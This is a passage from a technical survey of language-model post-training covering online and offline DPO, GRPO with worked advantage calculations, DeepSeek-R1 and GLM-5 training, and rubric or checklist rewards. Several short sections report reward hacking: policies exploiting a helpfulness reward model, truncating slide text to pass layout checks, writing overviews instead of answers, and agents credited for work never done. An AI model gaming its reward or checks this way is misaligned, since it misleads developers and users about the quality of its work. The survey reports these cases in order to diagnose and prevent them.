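| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| DPO, copy updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 |
| DPO, copy updated every step | 58.7 | 83.1 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 |

Online DPO did as well as GRPO on mathematics and better on AlpacaEval. The answers used for training did not have to come from the latest version of the model. Updating the copy that generated them only every 100 steps gave 58.9% on Math500.

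This experiment doesn't settle the puzzle, because the checker and the reward model had information that the fixed pairs lacked, and each new answer let the policy learn more of it. Swamy and colleagues removed that advantage by fitting the reward model to the same pairs that offline DPO used. They sampled 25 summaries per prompt from Pythia models that summarize Reddit posts, ranked them with the reward model, and ran DPO on the best and worst. The loss, settings and starting model were the same as for offline DPO. The online policies still won by about 10 to 12 percentage points when GPT-4o was used as the judge, and the lead stayed about the same when both methods used only a fraction of the pairs.

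### Why the argument fails

Fresh answers cannot contain new human preferences, so the third step of the argument is sound. But when data and training time are limited, one method may use the same information better than another. There are several explanations for the difference.

**Coverage.** A fixed dataset leaves out most of what a new policy might write. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, express this as a condition on the ratio between the policy's probabilities and those of the source of the data, μ:

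$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\right]\le C$$

The left side is 1,000 if a policy always gives an answer that the source writes once in 1,000 times, and infinite if the source never writes that answer. According to a theorem from *The Importance of Online Data* (2024), cited by Raheja and Pochhi, offline methods such as DPO need a bound of this kind for every policy, while online RL needs it only for the best policy. No language dataset meets the condition for offline methods, because the source would have to write every possible answer with a probability of at least 1/C.

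Online RL can work with data that covers fewer of the possible answers because it computes the KL penalty on the policy's own answers. If the policy drifts toward answers absent from the data, the penalty rises. DPO's loss includes only the answers in the dataset. Xu and colleagues demonstrated this with a toy problem that had eight prompts and eight possible answers. For one answer that was not in the data, DPO raised the probability from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated missing answers, but the KL penalty kept PPO from making them common.

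Their safety experiments fit this explanation. A model fine-tuned on general instructions and then trained with DPO gave safe answers 55.4% of the time. Fine-tuning the model on safe answers from the preference dataset before DPO raised this to 71.8%. PPO reached 99.5% without the extra step.

Coverage explains only part of the online advantage. Tang and colleagues saved all the pairs from an online run, shuffled them, and trained an offline policy on them. Although the coverage was exactly the same, this policy did little better than ordinary offline training on most of the datasets. Swamy and colleagues point out that adding an on-policy KL penalty to DPO also closes only part of the gap with online training. Coverage may matter more for bigger models. When Tang and colleagues made the policy about 16 times larger, the shuffled data recovered much more of the online advantage on two of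 three datasets.

The shuffled run trained on the same answers as the online run, but in the wrong order. An online policy gets feedback on the mistakes it is making now, while shuffled data often concern mistakes it has stopped making or hasn't started to make. Light shuffling did no harm, which agrees with Lanchantin and colleagues' finding that training can use answers that are 100 steps old. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) connects timing with coverage. With large enough batches, each update brings the policy closer to the target, so its next answers cover the target better and the next update has a smaller error.

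Tang and colleagues used a finished online policy to generate a dataset of answers far better than the starting model's, but an offline policy trained on this dataset barely improved. Offline training worked better on pairs that included at least one answer from the starting model.

Swamy and colleagues doubt that fresh answers have value of their own. They argue that one could, in principle, compute the best policy from the reward model without sampling from the policy. That is true, but no one can do this computation for a language model, so the argument doesn't show that a real training run could manage without fresh answers. They have better evidence against a related idea, that extra labeled answers make it easier to find a good policy, because nearly tripling the number of prompts in online DPO barely changed the win rate.

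Developers often train reward models on a wider mix of data than they use for DPO. Swamy and colleagues give the example of a maze. A reward model can learn to recognize a successful route from some examples of routes that reach the exit without crossing a wall, but a policy has to learn which way to turn at every square. Reward models may therefore be able to learn from data that would be of little use to a policy.

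A wider mix of data can't be the main cause, because the gap appears even when both methods use the same pairs. When Swamy and colleagues used a narrow dataset in which the SFT model had written every answer, online DPO starting from the SFT model only matched offline DPO. However, a round of online DPO after offline DPO still improved the policy. In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, more varied data raised the 13-billion-parameter reward model's RewardBench score from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policy trained against it did slightly worse (61.6 against 62.2).

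Swamy and colleagues favor the explanation that judging a summary is easier than writing one. A reward model gives a finished summary a single score, while a policy has to choose each word so that the summary can still turn out well. DPO's implicit reward is computed from the policy's word-by-word probabilities, so learning that reward amounts to learning to write. If good judgment follows a fairly simple rule, a network can learn the rule from a limited number of pairs, and RL then only has to search among policies that are best under some simple rule. The equivalence proof doesn't capture this advantage because it covers what a network can represent, not how many examples it needs.

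Two results support the explanation. Reward models predicted held-out preferences better than DPO policies trained on the same pairs from the same checkpoint. Reward models much smaller than the policy were also about as good at picking its best summaries as reward models the size of the policy, which suggests that judging a summary doesn't take much capacity.

Swamy and colleagues also predicted that the online advantage would disappear if judging were no easier than writing, and they tested this in two ways. First, they limited summaries to two words, which makes writing almost as simple as judging. A round of online DPO then improved the offline policy's win rate by about 1 percentage point at most. Second, they replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a human-written reference text. To judge by this measure, a model has to know the reference, in which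 case it can simply write it out. Online DPO gave no improvement here, although another pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly.

The predictions came true, but other explanations could account for the results. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a fixed dataset covers them better. The ROUGE-L rule is very hard for a reward model to learn, and online training with a poor reward model would probably fail regardless of why online training usually works.

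A September 2026 experiment gives an idea of how much the separate model contributes. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, used 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models and a larger reward model in place of human judges. They fitted a separate preference model to the fixed pairs, then ran offline DPO on the same pairs, but blended each all-or-nothing label with the preference model's predicted probability. A pair might count as 80 to 20 instead of 100 to 0.

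The average win rate rose from 63.3% with ordinary DPO to 68.0%, while iterative DPO reached 72.7%. About half of iterative DPO's advantage over ordinary DPO in this experiment therefore required no fresh answers. The benefit shrank when the probabilities came from a DPO policy instead of a separate preference model. Zhang and colleagues also trained both kinds of model on randomly flipped labels. The DPO policy memorized them, while the separate model did no better than guessing, so the policy appears flexible enough to learn noise as well as preferences.

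*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that, with unlimited data, which method does better depends on which network is too limited. If the policy network can't represent the ideal policy but the reward model is good enough, RLHF does at least as well as DPO, even when DPO trains on fresh answers. If the reward model is the limited one, DPO does at least as well as RLHF, because it learns from the preferences directly instead of through a faulty reward. If both are limited in the same way, DPO and RLHF perform equally well, and online DPO can outperform both.

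Shi and colleagues construct a case with limited data in which only k of d features affect the true reward. With n samples, DPO's error is at least on the order of d/n, while a reward model designed to use few features can reach an error of about (k log d)/n. If 10 of 10,000 features matter, these errors are 10,000/n and 92/n, ignoring constants. Real preferences may not depend on so few features, but the example shows how a separate reward model can learn more accurately from the same pairs.

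### Choosing a method

| | Fixed pairs (DPO) | Fresh pairs (iterative or online DPO) | RL (PPO or GRPO) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Budget | Too small to generate answers during training | Enough to generate and score answers | Enough to tune the run as well |
| Stability | Few settings, but the policy can drift toward answers outside the data | The same simple loss, with a risk of repeating the scorer's errors | Sensitive to batch size, prompts and other settings |
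| Available reward | Pairs only, or labels too noisy to fit a good reward model | A scorer that ranks the policy's answers correctly | A scorer whose sizes of difference are also meaningful, or an automatic check |
| Desired behavior | Close to what the policy writes and well covered by the pairs | Something the policy already does occasionally | The same, but needing a longer run to become common |

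On a small budget, better pairs are likely to help more than a more elaborate algorithm, given Ivison and colleagues' results. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, offline DPO took 0.92 hours, the version with blended labels 1.55 hours and iterative DPO 2.67 hours. The difference can be much larger for agents that search the web or use tools, because each fresh answer is a long series of actions. *OffSeeker* (2026) avoids generating fresh answers during training by using about 21,000 fixed pairs to train research agents. It takes the two best and two worst attempts at each task and pairs them in every combination.

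Online DPO is a compromise on complexity. It needs a reward model but not PPO's value model (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). RL is harder to keep stable, even for a group that has made it work before. When Ivison and colleagues applied their PPO recipe to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, it scored 65.8, compared with 64.1 for DPO. Adding more mathematics and code to the training prompts lowered PPO's score to 58.9, below the SFT model's 61.3.

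How well an online method works depends on how accurate its scorer is. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of noise by flipping some of the preference labels. With 30% flipped, iterative DPO still beat offline DPO, by 54.4% to 49.1%. With 45% flipped, iterative DPO fell to 11.3% and offline DPO to 37.6%. A scorer can also become outdated as the policy changes. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses a half-billion-parameter model to label answers for a 3-billion-parameter model. The method works well offline, but according to the paper, it may do worse online unless developers keep updating the reward model.

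None of these methods can reinforce an answer that the policy never writes. According to *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), online preference training mostly reshapes what a model can already do. On APPS, Xu and colleagues' model often failed to produce any correct program in five attempts, so they used correct solutions from the dataset as the preferred answers. If a model produces the desired behavior that rarely, developers usually need SFT on good examples before either kind of preference training can help.

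## Using checkable answers as the reward

A reward model can misjudge an answer, but for some problems a program can determine whether the answer is right. In RL with verifiable rewards, developers keep the RLHF objective and its KL penalty, but replace the reward model with a check:

$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if the answer is correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named the method in *Tülu 3* and set α to 10. Others had already used such checks, but only to improve models' mathematical ability.

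The first advantage is that nobody has to judge each answer. People supply a reference answer or a set of tests once per problem, and a program can then grade any number of attempts. DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model for 10,400 steps with 512 answers per step, or about 5.3 million in total.

A sound check can also withstand more optimization than a learned score. A policy can't raise its reward for 17 × 23 by writing a longer or more confident answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) uses no reward models on reasoning problems, on the grounds that policies tend to exploit them during large-scale RL and that retraining them takes more compute. DeepSeek also let the policy move further from its starting point by setting β to only 0.001 and replacing the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps.

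### Building the checks

For mathematics, DeepSeek collected 26,000 problems with known answers. The policy has to put its final answer in a set format, such as a box, so that a program can find it and compare it with the reference. The comparison has to treat equivalent answers, such as 0.5 and 1/2, as the same. DeepSeek used the algebra library SymPy for this when filtering examples for SFT.

For code, the check runs the program on test cases. DeepSeek gathered 7,655 problems from the contest sites Codeforces and AtCoder, which don't publish their original tests. It had an earlier model write programs that generate inputs, including some large enough to make slow solutions exceed the time limit. It then used correct submissions to remove invalid tests, and selected from the rest tests that known wrong submissions failed.

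Exact instructions need a different kind of check. Lambert and colleagues took ordinary requests, added constraints such as a minimum length, and wrote a function to check each type.

Software agents work in a real code repository, so the check must also cover side effects. *GLM-5* (2026), from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes more than 10,000 environments in nine programming languages, built from reported issues and the code changes that resolved them. Their fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and pass once the issue is fixed. Their pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after a correct fix, so a failure after the agent's change shows that it has broken something else.

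The GLM-5 team also generated thousands of command-line tasks. One agent built each task with its own container and test script, and another refined it and closed off shortcuts. For web search, the team generated questions from facts on more than two million pages. It removed questions that a model without tools answered correctly at least once in eight attempts, and questions that an early search agent solved in a few steps. A verification agent then rejected questions with several valid answers, inconsistent evidence or a wrong label.

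### How GRPO works

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is a version of PPO without the value model. The value model is usually about as large as the policy, and it has to predict the final reward from a partial answer. This is especially hard for long reasoning, because the policy may later retract what it has written. GRPO instead compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt:

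1. The policy writes a group of G answers to a prompt.
2. The check gives each answer a reward, r_i.
3. The software subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

4. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, A_i, and the software updates the policy with PPO's clipped objective. The KL penalty is a separate term in the loss instead of a deduction from the reward.

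Suppose the policy writes eight answers. Two are right and earn a reward of 1, and the other six earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the right answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely.

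A right answer gets a larger advantage when fewer of the answers are right. If only one of the eight is right, its advantage is +2.65, and each wrong answer gets −0.38. If seven are right, each gets +0.38, and the wrong answer gets −2.65.

If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The policy then learns nothing from the check, so the choice of problems matters. If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, only 8% of groups of eight contain a right answer. That rises to 15% for groups of 16 and 47% for groups of 64. If the policy solves a problem half the time, over 99% of groups of eight contain both right and wrong answers.

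Developers can therefore use larger groups or choose problems of the right difficulty. Lambert notes that GRPO often runs with far more samples per prompt than PPO. DeepSeek used 64 samples per prompt for DeepSeekMath and 16 for R1. The GLM-5 team kept mathematics and science problems that its previous model, GLM-4.7, rarely or never solved but stronger models could. As the policy improves, useful problems become too easy.

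GRPO's main advantage over PPO is convenience. When DeepSeek compared them on mathematics problems using a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse with a common default setting but came close to GRPO after tuning. The algorithm can also be chosen separately from the reward. DeepSeekMath used GRPO with a learned reward model, while Tülu 3 used PPO with automatic checks.

### Tülu 3: a short final stage

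For the RLVR stage, Lambert and colleagues used 29,946 prompts, about half of them mathematics problems and half instructions with constraints. (Some later accounts give a figure of about 10,000.) The table shows scores before and after this stage, for models of three sizes:

| Benchmark | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 84.3 → 87.6 | 93.5 → 93.5 | 94.2 → 95.5 |
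| MATH (competition mathematics) | 42.0 → 43.7 | 62.3 → 63.0 | 59.9 → 67.3 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 81.1 → 82.4 | 82.6 → 83.2 | 85.0 → 86.0 |
| Average of all benchmarks | 64.4 → 64.8 | 75.9 → 76.0 | 79.6 → 80.7 |

Most gains were small and limited to the skills covered by the training prompts. The 70-billion-parameter model did not improve on GSM8K, probably because it already solved nearly all the problems. Some runs of the smallest model reached 89.4 on GSM8K, but they tended to do worse on other tests.

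Lambert and colleagues also tried adding a reward model's score to the check's result, but this made the results noisier, and the check alone did better on GSM8K. Even with the check alone, average scores usually fell when a weaker KL penalty let the policy move too far. A policy can therefore earn correct rewards on one kind of problem while losing other abilities.

### DeepSeek-R1: reinforcement learning at scale

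DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from its base model without SFT because it thought examples written by people might limit which ways of solving problems the policy would explore. It used a short prompt to tell the model to reason first and then answer. The reward was the sum of two scores, one for a correct answer and one for following the required format.

During training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. Its responses grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although it was not directly rewarded for doing so. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the run cost about $202,000, not counting the base model.

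R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek therefore started again from the base model and trained it in four stages: SFT, RL on reasoning problems, more SFT and a mixed round of RL.

For the first stage, DeepSeek kept R1-Zero's correct, readable solutions. People rewrote some in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in that style, and people checked the results. *DeepSeek-R1* reports "thousands" of examples in this set, far fewer than the 100,000 or more in some other accounts. In the second stage, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the right language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance. The third stage covered reasoning, writing and other general tasks.

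| Benchmark | R1-Zero | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | R1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces rating | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| IFEval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

The first stage made the model much better at following instructions but worse at mathematics, and RL on reasoning problems recovered most of the loss. R1-Zero still beat the finished R1 on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (88.1 against 78.8) and on graduate-level science questions (75.8 against 71.5), so making the model pleasant to use lowered its scores on some tests.

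The last stage ran for 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek used its reward models for helpfulness and safety only in the final 400. When it used them for more steps, the policy began to exploit the helpfulness model, and its reward kept rising while its performance on Codeforces problems fell. Even this brief use may explain much of the jump on AlpacaEval. Nature published the work in September 2025, and Nature Asia's press summary gives the same AIME scores for R1-Zero and R1.

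### From single answers to agents

DeepSeek did little RL on software engineering for R1 because the tests took too long to run. By 2026, this kind of training was central, and GLM-5 had a separate RL stage for agents. GLM-5's reasoning stage dropped the KL penalty to speed up improvement.

Training on agent tasks raises problems that training on mathematics does not. A sandbox may crash through no fault of the model, and counting the crash as a failure would penalize good work. The GLM-5 team excludes crashed attempts. If more than half of the attempts in a group are valid, it repeats some of them to fill the gaps; otherwise it drops the group.

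Xiaomi's report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) shows how large these runs have become. Each training step uses 1,568 prompts with 16 attempts each, and an attempt averages roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens. Xiaomi discards a prompt's group of attempts if they all pass or all fail. RL cost $2.6 million for the larger model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, and raised its score on the software benchmark DeepSWE from 58.4 to 72.6. For the smaller model, RL cost $0.9 million and raised the score from 48.7 to 65.7.

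Passing the tests is a coarse measure of such long work, because clean and convoluted solutions that both pass get the same reward. Xiaomi added a grader that compares the attempts in a group and favors the more accurate and efficient ones. The grader accounted for 12.7% of the larger model's RL cost.

The algorithm has become less important. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that DeepSeek made no changes to its training methods and attributes "essentially all" of the gains to larger, more varied and more checkable tasks and environments. Grading is now the difficulty. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), the limiting factor in training agents is often verifying what they did. For example, an agent rewarded on the basis of a logged summary may get credit for work it never did.

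### Does it add new abilities?

A common way to study this is to give a model several attempts at each problem. Pass@1 is the share of problems it solves in one attempt, and pass@k is the share it solves at least once in k attempts. If RL only makes existing abilities more reliable, it should raise pass@1, but the base model should catch up on pass@k when k is large.

*DeepSeekMath* reported early signs of this in 2024. RL made the model's most common answer right more often but did not raise pass@k. DeepSeek suggested this might be because it used only questions from the SFT stage and a simple way of sampling answers. According to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues also found that base models catch up with their RL-trained versions at large k.

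Zhang and colleagues looked for the changes that produce the gain. They used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter model, then ran it alongside its base model on 120 AIME problems. The base model wrote each answer, except at the roughly 4% of positions where the two models' most likely next tokens differed. At those positions, they used the GRPO-trained model's token.

| Model | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@16 (%) |
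| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2 | 35.0 |
| Base model with the RL model's tokens at about 4% of positions | 18.4 | 43.3 |
| RL model | 19.3 | 40.0 |

The borrowed tokens recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1, and the opening word "Alright" alone recovered 35%. With 256 attempts per problem, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems and the RL model solved 61.4%, so RL had also made the answers less varied.

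This suggests that the base model could already do most of what the problems require. But a borrowed token affects everything that follows, and answers written this way were nearly twice as long as the base model's own. The choice of token mattered too. When Zhang and colleagues kept the same opening but used the base model's own most likely token at the later positions, pass@1 reached only 14.7%. A method that favors answers already likely under the base model brought no consistent gain on these problems either. Choosing the right tokens at a few decisive points may itself be a skill.

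*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL does create new abilities, by improving simple skills that the model then combines. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If training on easier problems raises its success rate to 90% per step, it will solve the problem 12% of the time. The model can then solve a problem that was practically out of reach, even though none of the steps is new. The paper also cites experiments on synthetic tasks in which RL raised pass@k substantially.

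*Large Language Model Post-Training* takes a middle position, adding that stronger guidance during RL can bring difficult lines of reasoning within reach.

For small models and contest mathematics, the evidence favors the view that RL mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. It is less informative about the long agent runs of 2026, which use far more compute and more varied tasks. Base models also differ in what they learned before RL. DeepSeek acknowledges that R1's base model was trained on a large amount of mathematics and code, and on web pages containing many answers written by OpenAI's models. Greater reliability is still valuable, because a user who can't check 256 answers benefits little from one of them being right.

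### When the check is wrong or incomplete

When a reference answer is wrong, training reinforces answers that match it and discourages correct ones. Suppose six of eight answers are correct and the other two match a mistaken reference. GRPO gives each wrong answer an advantage of +1.73 and each correct one −0.58. Careful labeling reduces such errors but doesn't eliminate them. *DeepSeekMath* reports that about 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, a dataset in which trained annotators marked steps of mathematical reasoning.

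Weak tests reward work that only looks finished. When the GLM-5 team trained a model to make slides, part of the reward came from layout rules. The model learned to satisfy some of these rules by cutting off text that didn't fit or manipulating the spacing, so the team had to change the software that displayed the slides. Similarly, a program that counts words can confirm that an essay is long enough but not that it makes sense.

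A right answer can also come from bad reasoning. If a policy guesses on a multiple-choice question with four options, two out of eight sampled answers will be right on average. GRPO then gives those lucky guesses the same advantage, +1.73, as it would give sound solutions. R1's training data included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) points out that even in a mostly sound solution, every step gets the same credit, including mistakes the policy later corrected. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) names two further concerns in its title, that the written reasoning may be impossible to verify and that it may not be what produced the answer.

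Finally, many tasks have no suitable check. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training because their correctness was hard to determine. Software can check a proof in a formal language such as Lean, but a proof in ordinary prose must first be translated into one. Writing usually has no single correct result to compare with. Where DeepSeek had no reliable reward, it had human annotators create examples for SFT and limited RL to a few hundred steps.

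## Using rubrics and model judges as the reward

For tasks that no program can check, such as giving medical advice or writing a persuasive essay, developers have a language model judge answers against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. The combined verdicts become the reward for RL.

### From criteria to a score

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. A person or a language model writes criteria for the prompt and gives each one a weight. A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault.
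2. The policy writes several answers.
3. A judge model decides whether each answer meets each criterion, and records v = 1 if it does and v = 0 if it doesn't.
4. The software adds up the weights of the criteria that the answer meets and divides by the sum of the positive weights:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,v_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with the blood thinner warfarin. An answer gets 5 points for advising the user to check with a doctor first, 3 for explaining the risk of bleeding and 2 for mentioning paracetamol as a possible alternative. It loses 4 points if it recommends a dose of ibuprofen. The score is the total divided by 10, the sum of the positive weights. An answer that meets only the first two criteria scores (5 + 3)/10 = 0.8. An answer that meets all three but also recommends a dose scores (5 + 3 + 2 − 4)/10 = 0.6. If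 these are the only two answers in a GRPO group, training makes the shorter, safer one more likely.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly different formula, which gives points for avoiding a fault and divides by the sum of all the weights. The two answers then score 12/14 ≈ 0.86 and 10/14 ≈ 0.71. For any one prompt, the two formulas' scores differ only by a shift and a rescaling. GRPO's standardization removes both, so the advantages are the same.

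The judge can also read the whole rubric and give one overall score, weighting the criteria itself. This is harder to inspect than a weighted sum, but it has advantages.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) distinguishes a rubric for a single prompt from a constitution, whose principles apply to every prompt. It also notes that yes-or-no criteria are easy to add up but coarse, while written critiques contain more detail but are hard to turn into a number.

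Rubrics are useful even when the final answer can be checked automatically. The check can't detect a lucky guess, but a rubric can penalize spurious steps in the reasoning. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) also cites a study in which using checks for closed problems and rubrics for open-ended ones worked better than either alone.

### Rules, scalar reward models and generative reward models

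The reward models of 2022 were scalar: they read an answer and output a number. A generative reward model is a language model that writes out an assessment before it gives a score, and the assessment can follow a rubric. The GLM-5 team combined both kinds with rule-based rewards in its RL stage for general conversation and writing. *GLM-5* describes their strengths and weaknesses:

| Reward | Strengths | Weaknesses |
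| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule-based function | Precise and easy to interpret | Covers only what a fixed rule can express |
| Scalar reward model | Consistent scores and efficient training | The policy can more easily exploit superficial patterns |
| Generative reward model | Harder to exploit | Scores vary more |

Scores vary because a generative model may write a different assessment each time it grades the same answer. If the errors are independent, averaging 25 scores reduces the typical error to one-fifth that of a single score. But averaging can't remove a bias that affects every score in the same way.

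The GLM-5 team also used answers written by human experts as examples of style. It had found that optimizing only on model-written answers tended to make the text verbose and formulaic.

Generative reward models also take more compute. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), which introduces the generative reward model DeepSeek-GRM, reports that such models are much slower than scalar models of the same size and that this limits their use in online RL. DeepSeek-GRM also did worse than scalar models on tasks with checkable answers.

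DeepSeek moved toward generative judging in stages. V3's reward model learned from preference data that included the reasoning behind each judgment, which DeepSeek hoped would reduce reward hacking (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). For V4, DeepSeek stopped using scalar reward models for tasks that are hard to check. Instead, the policy itself acts as the judge, using data built around rubrics. RL trains it to judge as well as to answer, so better reasoning should also improve its scoring (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026).

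DeepSeek reports that this method needs far fewer human annotations than a scalar reward model. It calls the resulting scores "highly robust", but its description of the method includes no comparison with a scalar reward model. A policy that judges its own answers might also overlook its own mistakes.

### Rubrics compared with plain ratings

Gunjal and colleagues tested whether rubrics work better than just asking a judge for a rating. They had GPT-4o and o3-mini write rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, guided by reference answers. One rubric, for a question about treating severe acidosis, gives 5 points for using the right formula, 5 for recommending the right initial dose and 4 for explaining why that dose should only partly correct the acidosis. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o mini as the judge.

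The best results came from having the judge read the rubric and give one overall score. Compared with training on a plain rating from 1 to 10, this raised scores by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. The gain was up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

A smaller experiment, with 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 for testing, shows where the gains came from:

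| Training signal | HealthBench score (%) |
| --- | --- |
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4 |
| Plain rating | 23.9 |
| Rating by a judge that sees a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9 |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8 |

The best rubric beat the plain rating by 12 points, but showing the judge a reference answer alone gained 7.8 points. A rubric therefore helps most when no reference answer is available. The choice of weights mattered little: the score was 38.8% without importance labels and 37.2% with the full rubric. Using only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. In the main experiment, a generic rubric did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

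GPT-4o mini judged the answers in both training and evaluation, and HealthBench is itself scored with rubrics, so some of the improvement on HealthBench may come from learning to score well under this kind of grading. The gain was smaller on GPQA-Diamond, which is a more independent test.

### Checklists compared with reward models

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics to label preference pairs instead of using them in RL. For each of 130,000 real user instructions, a large Qwen model used several answers of varying quality to write a checklist of the ways an answer could fail. This worked better than writing the checklist from the instruction alone.

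The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 Instruct model then wrote two answers to each instruction. The large model scored both on every item, averaging 25 scores each time. For items such as "does the text contain three commas?", it also wrote a program to check the answer. Viswanathan and colleagues kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item and trained the small model on them with DPO. They repeated the experiment with other sources of preference labels:

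| Source of labels | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (before training) | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| The same judge without a checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Checklists | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

InFoBench and FollowBench test how well models follow instructions with several requirements, and the FollowBench figure is the percentage of answers that meet all of them. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure how often a judge prefers the model's answer on more ordinary requests, and the AlpacaEval figures are corrected for length. Checklists were the only source that improved every score, but the Skywork reward model did better on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. The title's claim therefore holds for following detailed instructions,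 but not for everything users ask.

The same judge did much worse without a checklist. For example, it gave 100 points to both a correct Spanish translation and one full of incoherent fragments from several languages. With the checklist, it gave them 95 and 0, respectively.

Checklist scores were also less accurate than the two reward models on most of the original RewardBench, especially on safety (71.4%, compared with over 90%). As in Razin and colleagues' experiments, training with the more accurate scorer did not always produce the better model. The main drawback was that scoring the answers took about four days on eight GPUs. Reducing the number of scores per item from 25 to 5 cut the time by more than half, but made the gains on FollowBench less consistent.

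Checklists did not prevent reward hacking. In early runs, the policy sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer. Viswanathan and colleagues fixed this by adding an item to every checklist that required the response to address the request directly, without unnecessary or off-topic information.

### Learning the criteria from preferences

The criteria can also come from preference data. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, train two 8-billion-parameter models, one to write rubrics and one to judge with them. After some SFT, training alternates between two steps:

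1. With the rubric writer frozen, the judge compares two answers and earns a reward when its choice matches the label in the preference data.
2. With the judge frozen, the writer earns a reward when its rubric leads the judge to the labeled choice.

If both models were trained at once, each would be learning from a model that was still changing. The judge is trained first because the writer's early rubrics vary a lot, which would make its updates noisy.

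The resulting system, Rubric-ARM, improved on earlier methods by an average of 4.7% across nine tests of reward models. It can label pairs for DPO or supply the reward for online RL. In RL, the judge compares each sampled answer with one that the policy produces by always choosing its most likely next token, then repeats the comparison with the order swapped. An answer scores 1 if it wins both comparisons, 0.5 if it wins one and 0 if it wins neither.

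In 2022, InstructGPT trained its reward model directly on human comparisons, which left the criteria behind its scores implicit in the model's weights. Rubric-ARM instead uses comparisons to find written criteria that account for people's choices, which developers can read and edit to remove bad ones. The policy then learns from judgments based on those criteria.

But the criteria can only be as good as the labels. If labelers prefer long answers, the rubric writer can earn its reward with criteria that favor "thorough" ones. The data for the SFT stage also draw on UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4 rather than people.

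### How accurate must the judge be?

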